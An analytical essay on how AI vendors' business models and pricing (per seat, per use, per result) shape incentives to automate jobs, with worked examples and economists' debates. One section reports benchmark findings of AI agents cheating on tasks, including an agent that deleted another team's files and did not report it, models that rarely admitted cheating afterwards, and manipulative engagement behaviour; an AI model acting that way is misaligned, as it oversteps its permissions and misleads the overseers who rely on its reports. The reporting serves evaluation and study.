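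The economists have their own interests in this question. Autor acknowledges support from a Google fellowship programme, and all three are working with small technology companies and nonprofits to help develop a tool for teachers.

### Amodei's forecast of job losses

In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Amodei defended enterprise revenue and later repeated his forecast, first made in 2025, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

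In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains why he doesn't expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier machines. When machines did 90% of the work on a farm, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Later, machines did almost everything and people moved to factories. Amodei thinks AI is advancing too quickly for people to adjust as they did then, and that it will be able to do many of the new jobs too. He also worries that it is overtaking people with less intellectual ability first, a problem that retraining cannot easily fix.

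His last reason is that AI companies look for the gaps in each model and train the next one to close them, whereas a machine usually leaves gaps for people to fill. His customers help by reporting what the model gets wrong. If he is right, AI companies will train the next model to do the 20% of a job that Levie expects people to keep, and business customers have good reason to help them.

Amodei sounded more hopeful at a press briefing on financial services on May 5, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he said people whose jobs are 90% automated could spend all their time on the other 10% and become ten times as productive. Lichtenberg saw this as a change in Amodei's story and wondered whether the gloomier version had become too damaging for Anthropic. But the January essay includes the same calculation, and describes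 it as the stage before machines do nearly everything. At the briefing, Amodei also warned that AI's speed could cause "big disruption".

His forecast does not contradict his defence of enterprise revenue. In the defence, he compares selling to businesses with selling advertisements, while his forecast is about what AI will do to jobs regardless of who sells it. He could believe both that heavy job losses are coming and that a company funded by businesses will at least avoid making addictive products.

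But the forecast does conflict with the broader claim that business revenue gives a vendor a stake in workers' welfare. When an employer stops filling entry-level office jobs and uses Claude for the work, it pays Anthropic. If Amodei is right about the jobs, some of the revenue he regards as well aligned will come from the harm he warns about. He comes close to admitting this in the essay. Some customers want to cut costs and others want to do more, and he writes that "any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both". He also writes that steering customers towards doing more may buy some time.

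Amodei's forecast is still a prediction, and he sells the product. In January he agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. Employers who hear his warning that AI can do half of all entry-level office work also learn how much they might save by buying it, although Amodei, replying to critics such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, denies that his warnings are marketing.

### Gans's objections

The economist Joshua Gans also wants technology to make incomes more equal, but the essay by Acemoglu and colleagues annoyed him. He argues that their definition of pro-worker technology is paradoxical. Under that definition, a tool must expand what workers can do, which tends to spread expertise, and also make expertise more valuable, which normally means keeping it scarce.

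The paradox holds for the Assistant but not for every tool, because the value of expertise depends on demand as well as supply. If space companies need 10,000 mechanics and Liftoff trains 2,000, more people will have the skill, and it can still pay well until supply catches up with demand. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that Liftoff's first trainees may one day resent a successor that makes it easier for others to join them.

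Gans's best example is education. Literate people did very well when few others could read and write, and mass schooling ended their advantage. By the essay's reasoning, schools are an expertise-levelling technology with mixed effects on workers, yet hardly anyone would deny that universal education was pro-worker.

Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that "ambiguous" doesn't mean "bad", since they say a technology can fail their test and still be desirable. Their position is consistent, but this makes the label less useful. A government that supported only unambiguously pro-worker tools would pass over one that spread mechanics' expertise as schools spread literacy. That tool might most benefit people who lack expertise, who are often the worst paid.

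Whether ride-hailing apps helped workers depends on which workers are counted. The apps removed the need to know a city's streets or own a taxi licence. Between 2000 and 2018, the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% to 55% of the average for all workers, but many more people became drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues do not class the apps as pro-worker, although they acknowledge the benefit to new drivers.

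Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which category a tool will fall into. The economists hope their teaching aid will make teachers more effective and perhaps lead schools to hire more of them, but Gans points out that it might instead let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, takes up his critique and adds the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and gave tellers other work. Lichtenberg draws the opposite lesson from cash machines, because the number of tellers fell sharply over two decades. Both can be right about different periods, so it is risky to judge a product's effect on workers soon after its release.

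Finally, Gans objects that the essay never identifies the market failure. With fossil fuels, economists could point to pollution that nobody was paying for. He finds it hard to see what the market is mispricing with AI, or how the essay's policies would correct it.

This objection is weak against the argument about employers. Rents are exactly this kind of mispricing, since the retailer in the example must pay $54,000 for labour worth $40,000 elsewhere in the economy. The essay spends only a paragraph on rents, but Acemoglu and Restrepo work out the exact condition. Acemoglu and colleagues also point to the American tax code, which they say taxes hiring people more heavily than investing in software to replace them. Changing the tax code would address an identifiable cause of mispricing.

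Gans is more convincing about developers. Path dependence and enthusiasm for general intelligence might explain what companies build, but the essay does not show which price is wrong or by how much, and its authors expect the market to correct some of the problem over time. Their proposal to loosen occupational licensing also fits poorly with the rest of the essay. Licences are one source of rents, so weaker licensing would reduce the incentive to automate inefficiently, but only by cutting licensed workers' pay.

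Gans's objections don't show that what is useful to an employer is good for its workers. In the example, even when the tool costs $30,000 and the economy gains, the retailer and the vendor can both profit from a sale that leaves the agent $14,000 a year worse off. The objections do more to weaken the claim that developers build too many such tools, which would be hard to establish without the estimates that Acemoglu and colleagues say do not exist.

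## The case that the business model explains little

Amodei and his critics agree that whoever pays an AI company has a large effect on what it does. A third view holds that the effect is small. One reason to think so is that the companies keep changing how they earn money.

### Companies with several kinds of revenue

OpenAI began by selling to other businesses. Its first commercial product, in June 2020, was paid access to its models for developers to build into their own software. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and OpenAI launched a version for large companies in August 2023. A month later Anthropic, which had started with business customers, introduced Claude Pro for individuals. ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in February 2026. That September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced a new flagship model by listing strengths such as software engineering, cybersecurity and professional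 work. A launch page shows which customers a company hopes to attract, although it is an advertisement.

In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, an autumn 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive said he expected AI to make money through advertising, transactions, devices, consumer and business subscriptions, and usage fees. He said Microsoft was "in that business across all those meters". He also described a single subscription to GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, that would include coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other rivals. An employer who bought it would get Codex from OpenAI, a consumer company, and Claude from Anthropic, an enterprise vendor, on the same terms.

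Training a leading model is so expensive that developers have good reason to sell the same one to everybody. Advertisers, subscribers and corporate clients then influence the same model, and none can shape it entirely. But a company can build different products around that model. Google can show advertisements beside an AI answer in its search engine and leave them out of software it sells to a hospital. So even as companies become more alike, each kind of revenue may shape the product it pays for.

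### Competition between misaligned vendors

Competition might make AI vendors serve people well whatever their business model. Customers can change vendors quickly, as the market for coding agents shows. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who joined the interview with Nadella, told him that Microsoft's share of that market had fallen from well above 50% to under 25% in a year. Nadella replied that Microsoft had "no birthright" to win. But the loss of share did Microsoft little harm, because on Patel's figures the market had grown about tenfold and Microsoft's revenue from its coding assistant had roughly doubled.

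*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can protect a user even if no AI provider shares her interests. In the paper's model, a user must choose an action, and the providers know more than she does about the facts that determine the best choice. Each provider commits in advance to how its AI will respond in any conversation, much as a company does when it releases an AI model. The user knows these policies, talks to all the AIs and then does whatever looks best for her. The providers care only about which action she takes.

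The theorem requires the user's interests to lie close to some mixture of the providers' interests. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be a constant c and weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that for every a and y

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

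The number ε is the largest gap between the mixture and what the user wants. Collina and colleagues also assume that a perfectly aligned provider could lead her to her best action. Under these assumptions, in every Nash equilibrium (where no provider gains by changing its policy alone), her expected outcome is at most 2ε worse than with that perfect provider.

Their own example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, each selling one drug. The right drug is worth 0.7 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.5. Each provider cares about the patient as much as she does, but adds 0.3 if she prescribes its own drug and subtracts 0.3 if she prescribes anything else. For a patient who needs drug B, the values are:

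| Prescription | Doctor | Provider A | Provider B | Average of the two providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Drug B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Provider A wants the doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. But the average of the two providers' values matches her own exactly, so ε is zero.

Suppose that half of her patients need each drug, that neither AI tells her which, and that she prescribes drug A out of habit. She averages 0.6, provider A averages 0.9 and provider B averages 0.3. If provider B's AI starts telling her which drug each patient needs, every patient gets the right one, and she and both providers average 0.7. Provider B gains 0.4 from this change, so the silence could not have been an equilibrium. The proof shows more generally that when the providers' interests average out to the user's, any change that helps her must also help at least one of them.

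The protection can fail when the providers share a bias. A third group of patients might do best with no drug, which is worth 0.7 to the doctor, compared with 0.5 for either drug. If she doesn't know this and splits these patients evenly between the two drugs, each provider averages 0.5 on them. Each would get only 0.4 if she knew the truth, so neither tells her. No weighting can cancel a preference that both providers share, so the smallest possible ε is now 0.15. The theorem then guarantees the doctor only 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 she gets from the wrong treatment.

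AI vendors could easily share biases of this kind. Every vendor that bills by the token gains from longer answers, whether the customer is a bank or a student. The problem is worse for workers, because the theorem's guarantee applies to the person who makes the choice. When a retailer picks a support tool, competition pushes vendors towards what the retailer wants. The support agent has no say in that choice, and if every vendor earns more by taking over her work, no mixture of their interests will include hers.

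Convergence in business models also weakens the argument from competition. Its condition is easier to meet when providers earn money differently, since an advertising company and a company that bills by the token may be biased in different directions. If all providers come to rely on the same mix of revenue sources, they are more likely to share the same biases.

The basic theorem assumes a user who knows every AI's policy and responds perfectly, which few users could do. Collina and colleagues also prove a version for a user who only tends to choose the better action, and another for a user who tries each AI and then uses only the best one, as a company might when it signs a contract after a trial. This last version still needs the condition on mixed interests, but not the assumption that a perfect provider could lead the user to her best action. Businesses are better placed than individuals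 to run such trials, so under this result it matters somewhat who pays. The model leaves out prices and the cost of switching.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of AIs comes closer to a person's values than any single AI does. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a human, then under up to 100 rewordings of that prompt, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best mixture of the rewordings matched the "human" much better than any single one did. They found the same with film ratings and with real answers to opinion polls. But rewording a prompt produces errors in many directions, which is the easy case for a mixture, while commercial pressure could push every vendor in the same direction.

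### Test results across companies

If revenue strongly shaped how models behave, companies with similar revenue should have models that behave alike. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it. Some of the results, from Gray Swan and Faisal, are:

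| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The consumer company has the lowest rate. The gap between Google's best and worst models in the table is about 55 percentage points, compared with about 3 between the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The smaller gap may not mean much, because Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%. He also notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different Gray Swan test, which hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers.

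Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a different ranking when it tested older models. It ran each one 475 times on hacking exercises with set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models broke the rules in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's view that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model". Training differences could explain why two models from one company behave so differently, which the company's revenue cannot easily explain. Revenue may still matter indirectly, because companies choose what to train for partly based on what customers will buy.

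AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. This looks like a bias that the vendors share, so a buyer could not avoid it by switching vendors.

Test results on guessing don't divide the companies by source of revenue either. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics that test both how well a model recalls facts and whether it recognises gaps in its knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rates on the firm's leaderboard in late 2026, at 4% each.

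Google earns far more from advertising than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet its models guessed least often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%, so a low rate does not mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first by share of questions answered correctly, at 79%.

The test's leaders have also changed quickly. When it began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first overall because it seldom guessed. By about April 2026, a Grok model had the lowest guessing rate on the leaderboard, and by the autumn Gemini models did. The companies' main sources of revenue changed much less over that year.

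One older result fits the business-model explanation better. DarkBench tests models for manipulative behaviour, including attempts to form emotional bonds that keep people using a product. VentureBeat's *Darkness rising* reports that Claude Opus did best and that the two worst were Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Meta depends on advertising, so Amodei would predict its poor result. But Mistral 7B's French developer does not depend on advertising, and both models were free to download.

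### Reliability and whose interests a product serves

Defenders of the other two positions can reply that cheating and guessing are failures of reliability. A support tool that follows a retailer's instructions to wear shoppers down could still get a perfect score on both tests. Amodei could cite Gray Swan's results as support, because business customers want agents that don't cheat, and OpenAI now sells them coding agents, so it has the same reason as Anthropic to prevent cheating. That argument doesn't explain Gemini 3.8 Flash, since Google sells to businesses too.

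*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, comes closer to the question by testing how models affect their users. The researchers simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models and used another language model to judge them. The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how often they avoided harmful behaviour, which is a large difference to explain. But the rankings changed with the user's age and with how much weight each measure received.

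The models' worst area was learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. A worker whose pay depends on her expertise may be hurt more by this than by an occasional wrong answer. The test covers only people who talk to a model, so it leaves out anyone who loses a job to one.

There are also too few companies to isolate one cause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI differ in their sources of revenue, but also in size, training methods, prices and leadership. Any pattern among them therefore has several possible explanations, and so does the lack of a pattern, since one difference can hide the effect of another. OpenAI may be better at training agents not to cheat, and its agents might cheat even less, or more, if it had Anthropic's customers. The results count against the idea that the source of revenue outweighs everything else, but they cannot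 show that its effect is small. A more informative test would compare products from a single company that differ in who pays, such as ChatGPT's cheaper tiers, which carry advertisements, and the seats OpenAI sells to businesses.

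## How charging per seat, per use or per result changes the reward for automation

Two enterprise AI vendors can sell to the same retailer and have opposite incentives over how many people it employs. A vendor that charges for each member of staff loses money when the retailer cuts jobs, while one that charges for each query its AI finishes earns more as the AI takes over more of the work.

### A support team of 100

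Suppose a retailer has 100 support workers who each handle 600 queries a month. It pays a vendor $100 per worker each month for customer support software, a total of $10,000. The vendor then adds an AI agent that resolves half of the 60,000 queries. (Vendors advertise higher rates, such as the 65% that HubSpot, which sells sales and support software, gives for its own agent.) The retailer now needs only 50 workers and dismisses the rest.

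If the vendor charges only for seats, its revenue falls to $5,000. If it also charges $0.99 for each query the agent resolves, the price in Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk*, it collects another $29,700. Its total revenue is then $34,700, more than three times what it earned when all 100 people had jobs.

How high must the fee be for the vendor to come out ahead? Let s be the monthly price of a seat, q the number of queries a worker handles in a month, and f the fee per resolution. Each query that moves from a worker to the agent brings in f and costs the vendor s ÷ q in lost seat revenue, so displacement pays when

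f > s ÷ q.

In the example, the break-even fee, s ÷ q, is $100 ÷ 600, or about $0.17. At a fee of $0.10, the vendor would gain $3,000 and lose $5,000. Its $0.99 fee is nearly six times the break-even fee. Because running the agent costs money, f should be the fee minus computing costs. But even if each resolution cost the vendor $0.40, the remaining $0.59 would be more than three times the break-even fee.

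The formula assumes that the remaining queries take as long as the ones the agent handled, which is unlikely. Dustin Moskovitz, Asana's chairman, told Stratechery that a careful company could hand half of its support tickets to AI, but "it'll just be the easiest tickets". If a worker can handle only 400 of the harder queries a month, the retailer needs 75 people and dismisses 25. The vendor then loses only $2,500 in seat revenue, and its break-even fee drops to about $0.08. The harder work therefore saves 25 jobs but also makes automation more profitable for the vendor.

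### If demand doubles

Suppose that quick answers and growing sales double the number of queries to 120,000. The agent resolves half of them, the other half keeps all 100 workers busy, and nobody loses a job. The vendor earns $10,000 from seats and $59,400 from resolutions, twice what it earned when 50 workers lost their jobs.

| Case | Workers | Queries the AI resolves | Seat revenue | Fees at $0.99 | Vendor's total |
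|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI agent | 100 | 0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| AI resolves half | 50 | 30,000 | $5,000 | $29,700 | $34,700 |
| Demand doubles, AI resolves half | 100 | 60,000 | $10,000 | $59,400 | $69,400 |
| Demand doubles, AI resolves three quarters | 50 | 90,000 | $5,000 | $89,100 | $94,100 |

So a vendor that charges by result gains nothing from a dismissal itself. If the retailer in the second row had moved its 50 spare workers to other jobs that needed the same software, the vendor would have earned $5,000 more. Levie expects this outcome when he forecasts that agents will add to human seats.

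The last row shows why growth may not protect the workers for long. Even after demand has doubled, the vendor still gains $24,700 a month by improving its agent until it resolves three quarters of the queries, which eliminates 50 jobs. Each query that moves from a worker to the agent is worth about $0.82 to the vendor, whatever the level of demand. The vendor also has far more control over how good its agent is than over how many shoppers contact the retailer.

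### Charging for use

A vendor that charges for usage earns money whether the AI works alone or helps a person. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists credits at $500 per 100,000, and a typical action, such as looking up an order, uses 20 credits, or $0.10. In one of Salesforce's examples, a shopper asks where an order is and the agent answers in two actions, which cost $0.20. In another, an employee has the agent identify a customer, find the customer's cases and add a comment, which takes three actions and costs $0.30.

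At those prices, the vendor can earn more if the customer keeps all 100 support workers. If the agent helps them with all 60,000 queries at $0.30 each, the vendor earns $18,000 from usage and $10,000 from seats, for a total of $28,000. If the agent instead resolves half the queries alone at $0.20 each and helps the 50 remaining workers with the rest, the vendor earns $20,000.

That result depends on how much computation each task uses. If an agent took five actions to resolve a query alone, at a cost of $0.50, the vendor would earn slightly more by replacing the workers. A company that sells only usage has no seats to lose, so it has an incentive to favor whichever arrangement consumes more, including agents doing work that nobody needed. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, so its income depends much more on how much work Claude does than on whether a person used to do it.

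### Why the wage bill is at stake

If each support worker earns $54,000 a year, as in the earlier example about rents, the retailer pays each one $4,500 a month, or $7.50 per query. Wages for the whole team come to $450,000 a month, 45 times what the retailer spends on seats.

A vendor that sells seats can charge only for making the workers who use them more productive, while one that sells finished work can charge for part of the wages its customer saves. The retailer would pay up to about $7.67 for each resolution that lets it cut staff, since it saves $7.50 in wages and $0.17 in seat fees. At $0.99 per resolution, it pays the vendor $29,700 a month and saves $230,000 in wages and seat fees.

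People who write for investors say openly that software companies could earn more from budgets for labor and services than from budgets for software. Sacra's *Outcome-Based Pricing Shrinks Support Teams* describes Fin's pricing as a way to capture money that used to go to employees and outsourcing firms, "a much larger pool" than spending on helpdesk seats. In the optimistic case described in Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, software companies charge for completed work and so enter service markets "far larger than today's application budgets". In the interview with Nadella, Dylan Patel asked whether the market for software agents was "the $2 trillion of wages you pay people" or something larger. These remarks are good evidence of what investors hope software companies will earn, but they do not show that the companies will succeed or that the wages will disappear.

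Vendors have also begun to describe their products as labour. When Salesforce introduced its credits in May 2025, it said they would speed up a "shift toward limitless digital labor capacity" (Salesforce, 2025). It explained why some actions should cost more than others by comparing them with paying a neighbour's teenager $30 an hour to mow the lawn and paying a lawyer $300 an hour. Fin charges $9.99 when its agent identifies a promising sales lead, ten times its fee for answering a support query.

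Competition may keep vendors from taking much of the wage bill. On April 14, 2026, HubSpot changed its price from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. Its agent reportedly resolves 65% of conversations, so the old price came to about $1.54 per resolved conversation, and the new one is about two thirds lower. At $0.50, the retailer in the example would keep even more of the savings from cutting staff. But $0.50 is still three times the example's break-even fee, so competition could push prices much lower before vendors stopped profiting from displacement.

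### What vendors charge in late 2026

The four support vendors below sell AI agents to companies that also employ people to answer customers. The last column shows the seat price divided by 600 queries a month, as in the example.

| Vendor | Monthly price per human seat | Price of the AI agent | Break-even fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | From $29 on its own helpdesk; none on another company's | $0.99 per outcome | $0.05, or zero |
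| Zendesk | $19 to $115 on its listed plans | A fee per automated resolution, with no rate on its price page | $0.03 to $0.19 |
| Salesforce | $5 for basic access to AI agents, up to $550 or more | $2 per conversation, or about $0.10 per action | $0.01 to $0.92 |
| HubSpot | Varies by plan | $0.50 per resolved conversation | Varies by plan |

Fin, which was called Intercom until recently, also sells Copilot, an assistant for human support staff, at $35 per user per month. A retailer that bought Copilot and the basic seat would pay Fin $64 per worker per month. The break-even fee would then be about $0.11, and Fin's actual fee is nine times that. In Stripe's interview *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Fin's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, said the company had considered charging per seat or per use but chose to charge per result because "the value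 comes from the outcome, not the activity".

Plans on Zendesk's price page are "primarily seat-based", with a separate charge for each query the AI resolves. Based on customer reports and outside analyses, the software vendor Coworker puts that charge at roughly $1.50 for customers who commit in advance and $2.00 for those who pay as they go. If that is right, Zendesk earns several times as much from a query its AI resolves as from the human seat time it replaces, even on the $115 plan. Adding Zendesk's assistant for staff, which *Pricing for the #1 AI customer service solution* lists at $50 a month, raises the fee at which Zendesk would earn the same from both to only about $0.28.

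Zendesk's pricing does reward keeping staff in one way. Each human seat includes an allowance for AI resolutions, worth $5 a month on the Professional version of its main plan, so a retailer that cuts seats also loses some free automation. But Zendesk caps the allowance at $5,000 a year, which would buy about 3,300 resolutions at $1.50 each. That is less than 1% of the 360,000 the retailer in the example needs.

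Salesforce's incentives vary the most between contracts, because its most expensive seats cost so much. Suppose the retailer's 100 workers have the $550 edition and 50 of them leave. Salesforce loses $27,500 a month in seat revenue. If the customer pays by the action and the agent takes two actions per query, Salesforce earns back only $6,000, before counting the credits that come with the edition, so it loses money from the job cuts. If the customer pays $2 per conversation, Salesforce earns back at least $60,000, so it gains from them.

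Salesforce has also reduced its risk from lost seats. Futurum's *Salesforce Announces Flex Credit Pricing* describes an arrangement that lets customers convert user licences into AI credits and back. The $5,000 that the retailer in the example saves on seats would buy enough credits for 25,000 two-action queries, close to the 30,000 its agent handles. The retailer's payments to the vendor would hardly change, even though half its support staff would be gone. Atlassian, which sells project management software, has taken a milder step by including monthly allowances for AI and automation in its subscriptions and letting customers pay for more.

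### What counts as a result

Outcome pricing rewards whatever the contract counts as an outcome, which may not be what the shopper wanted. Fin counts a query as resolved if the shopper doesn't ask for more help after its last answer, so a shopper who gives up counts the same as one who gets her refund. Zendesk uses a stricter test. It waits for 72 hours of inactivity and, if the shopper has left no feedback, has an AI evaluate the conversation. Zendesk is then using AI to judge whether its own AI has earned a fee.

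Fin's definition also makes its fee a less exact measure of displacement than the example assumes. Its agent can follow a set procedure that ends by handing the case to a human, such as collecting the details of a damaged parcel before a worker decides what to do. Fin charges the full $0.99 for these cases too, even though a person finishes the job.

Moskovitz dislikes flat fees per ticket for a different reason. He told Stratechery that Asana's support queue receives questions from people planning weddings on free accounts and from the finance chief of a Fortune 500 company. He doesn't want to pay the same $1 for both, and would send the finance chief's question to a human or pay $1,000 for an AI to think hard about it. A flat fee gives the vendor little reason to spend more on the difficult question, whereas usage pricing rewards the extra effort whether or not it helps.

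### Vendors with seats to lose

In that interview, recorded on October 10, 2025, the interviewer suggested to Moskovitz that if Asana's AI became really effective, customers might need fewer people and so fewer seats. "I think that's real," Moskovitz answered, and added that he thought Asana's new chief executive, Dan Rogers, agreed. He had wanted to hire Rogers partly because Rogers had been moving his previous company, LaunchDarkly, towards usage pricing.

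Asana still charged for its core product by the seat, but it had already started charging for its AI product partly by use. Customers paid a fixed platform fee that included some tokens, then paid for any tokens beyond that. Some were paying tens of thousands of dollars with only ten seats. When Moskovitz saw those deals, he thought Asana should give those customers the seats for free. He hoped to lower the list price of a seat over time, and said "maybe it even goes to zero".

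Moskovitz also explained why the pricing change would take time. Asana was a public company with about $700 million in revenue, and a new product bringing in a few million would hardly show up in its results. If seat revenue fell before AI revenue had grown, investors would see only the fall, so, he said, "you can't go too fast". This is the clearest evidence that per-seat pricing can slow a vendor down, although it concerns how fast Asana changes its prices. Moskovitz did not say that Asana was holding back automation, and he gave an example of its AI sorting customer feedback, a task that had once taken staff hundreds of hours.

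Nadella proposed a different solution for Microsoft, selling seats for agents as well as people. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft's business of making tools for people would become "essentially an infrastructure business in support of agents doing work". An agent that works alone still needs a computer, an identity, security controls and a record of its actions. He said the per-user business is "not just per user, it's per agent", and he expected it to grow faster than the number of users.

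If vendors can sell seats for AI agents, they can keep their seat revenue when customers dismiss workers. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for each of 100 workers, then replaces 50 of them with 50 agents at the same price. The vendor still earns $10,000 a month. If five faster agents can do the work of those 50, the vendor would need to charge $1,000 for each agent to earn the same amount. Nadella had reason to reassure investors that Microsoft would still grow if its customers employed fewer people, and he called the evidence so far "early signs". But his plan makes seat pricing less protective of workers, because a seat need not belong to a person.

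### Whether seat pricing protects workers

The example gives some support to the idea that seat pricing protects jobs, because a vendor that loses $5,000 a month when 50 people leave has a reason to build assistants for them instead of agents that replace them. But the retailer decides whether to dismiss anyone, and for each job it cuts, it saves $4,500 a month in wages while the vendor loses $100. The vendor can at most withhold the tool or make it worse, and that works only if the retailer can't get it elsewhere.

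The retailer can usually buy an agent from another vendor. Fin, for example, works on Salesforce's and HubSpot's helpdesks as well as its own. On those two it charges nothing per seat, so it has no seat revenue to lose and profits from any fee above its running costs. Suppose such a rival can run its agent for less than $0.10 per query and offers to resolve the retailer's queries at that price. The rival collects $3,000 a month, and the seat vendor loses $5,000 and earns nothing in return. Holding back its own agent no longer protects the seat vendor's revenue, so it does better to sell that agent at almost any price that covers its costs.

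Sacra's *Outcome-based support pricing threatens Intercom* describes Fin as caught between the two positions, because on its own helpdesk it sells software that can reduce the number of seats its customers need. Two rivals, Decagon and Sierra, charge mainly by conversation or result and have no seat revenue to protect. Intercom built Fin anyway, as the argument about rivals would lead us to expect.

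Salesforce, which sells seats for human workers, has also bought a product that makes many of those seats unnecessary. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. It said that Fin's agents resolve 76% of support queries on average and would help companies reduce the cost of serving customers (Salesforce, 2026). The deal had closed by September (Dina, 2026). The purchase also absorbed a competitor that had no seats in Salesforce's helpdesk, which could give Salesforce more freedom to set prices and decide how fast to automate. Decagon and Sierra limit that freedom as long as customers can switch to them.

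Pricing also affects the retailer, whose incentives are the reverse of the vendor's. A seat fee makes each worker slightly more expensive to employ, while a fee per resolution makes each automated query more expensive, so a retailer whose staff have time to spare might prefer to let them answer it. Zendesk customers who reach their limit for AI resolutions can pay for more, or they can pause the AI agent and let more requests go to people. Zendesk recommends pausing for customers with strict budgets. If a seat price included unlimited automation, the retailer would have no such reason to limit it. The vendor would then lose money on every job its AI replaced, which helps explain why Zendesk caps the allowance it includes with each seat.

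None of these fees is large compared with wages. If a query costs $7.50 in wages, few retailers will decide against automating permanently because of a $0.99 charge, and few will dismiss a worker they need just to save $100 a month on a seat. The price structure affects what vendors build and promote more than what employers decide once a good agent is on sale.

### The fall in software shares

In early 2026, investors acted as though seat revenue was in danger. Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026) reports that on April 9 a large fund of software shares closed at its lowest since November 2023, down more than 27% for the year. An index of companies that sell software by subscription had lost almost 40%. Bloomberg attributed the fall to fears that AI products would reduce demand for established vendors' software and weaken those vendors' power to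 set prices.

Those fears were partly about jobs. Dubach explained that agents threaten per-seat revenue when fewer employees need licences, even if companies keep using the same software. But investors could also have sold because they expected customers to replace the software or demand lower prices, which could happen without anyone losing a job. The fall in share prices is evidence that investors expected AI to hurt these companies, but it doesn't show how many support workers or accountants they expected to lose their jobs, or that any already had.

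The shares then recovered. In August, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) called the fall "a misguided panic". *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reported that by October 6, American software shares were reaching new highs for the year as analysts raised their earnings forecasts. Several analysts thought the fears had been largely overstated. A week later, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) put one software fund's gain since April at 41%, which is more than the gain of about 37% needed to reverse a 27% fall.

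The recovery is no better as evidence that jobs were safe. Software companies' earnings could rise because customers kept their staff and bought agents as well, as Levie predicts, or because vendors found ways to charge for the work that staff used to do. Salesforce reported that annualised revenue from Agentforce, its product for building and running AI agents, had reached $1.2 billion in the quarter before it announced the Fin purchase, about three times the level of a year earlier. That figure includes revenue from both agents that help employees and agents that replace them. In the worked example, the vendor's revenue more than triples in the month that half the support team is dismissed, which would benefit its shareholders.

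## Whether tools bought by employers serve the employees who use them

The retailer pays for the support software, however the vendor charges, and the support staff have to work with it. Staff who dislike it can complain, avoid using it or leave, but they cannot cancel the contract. The vendor loses money only if their actions eventually persuade the retailer to buy something else.

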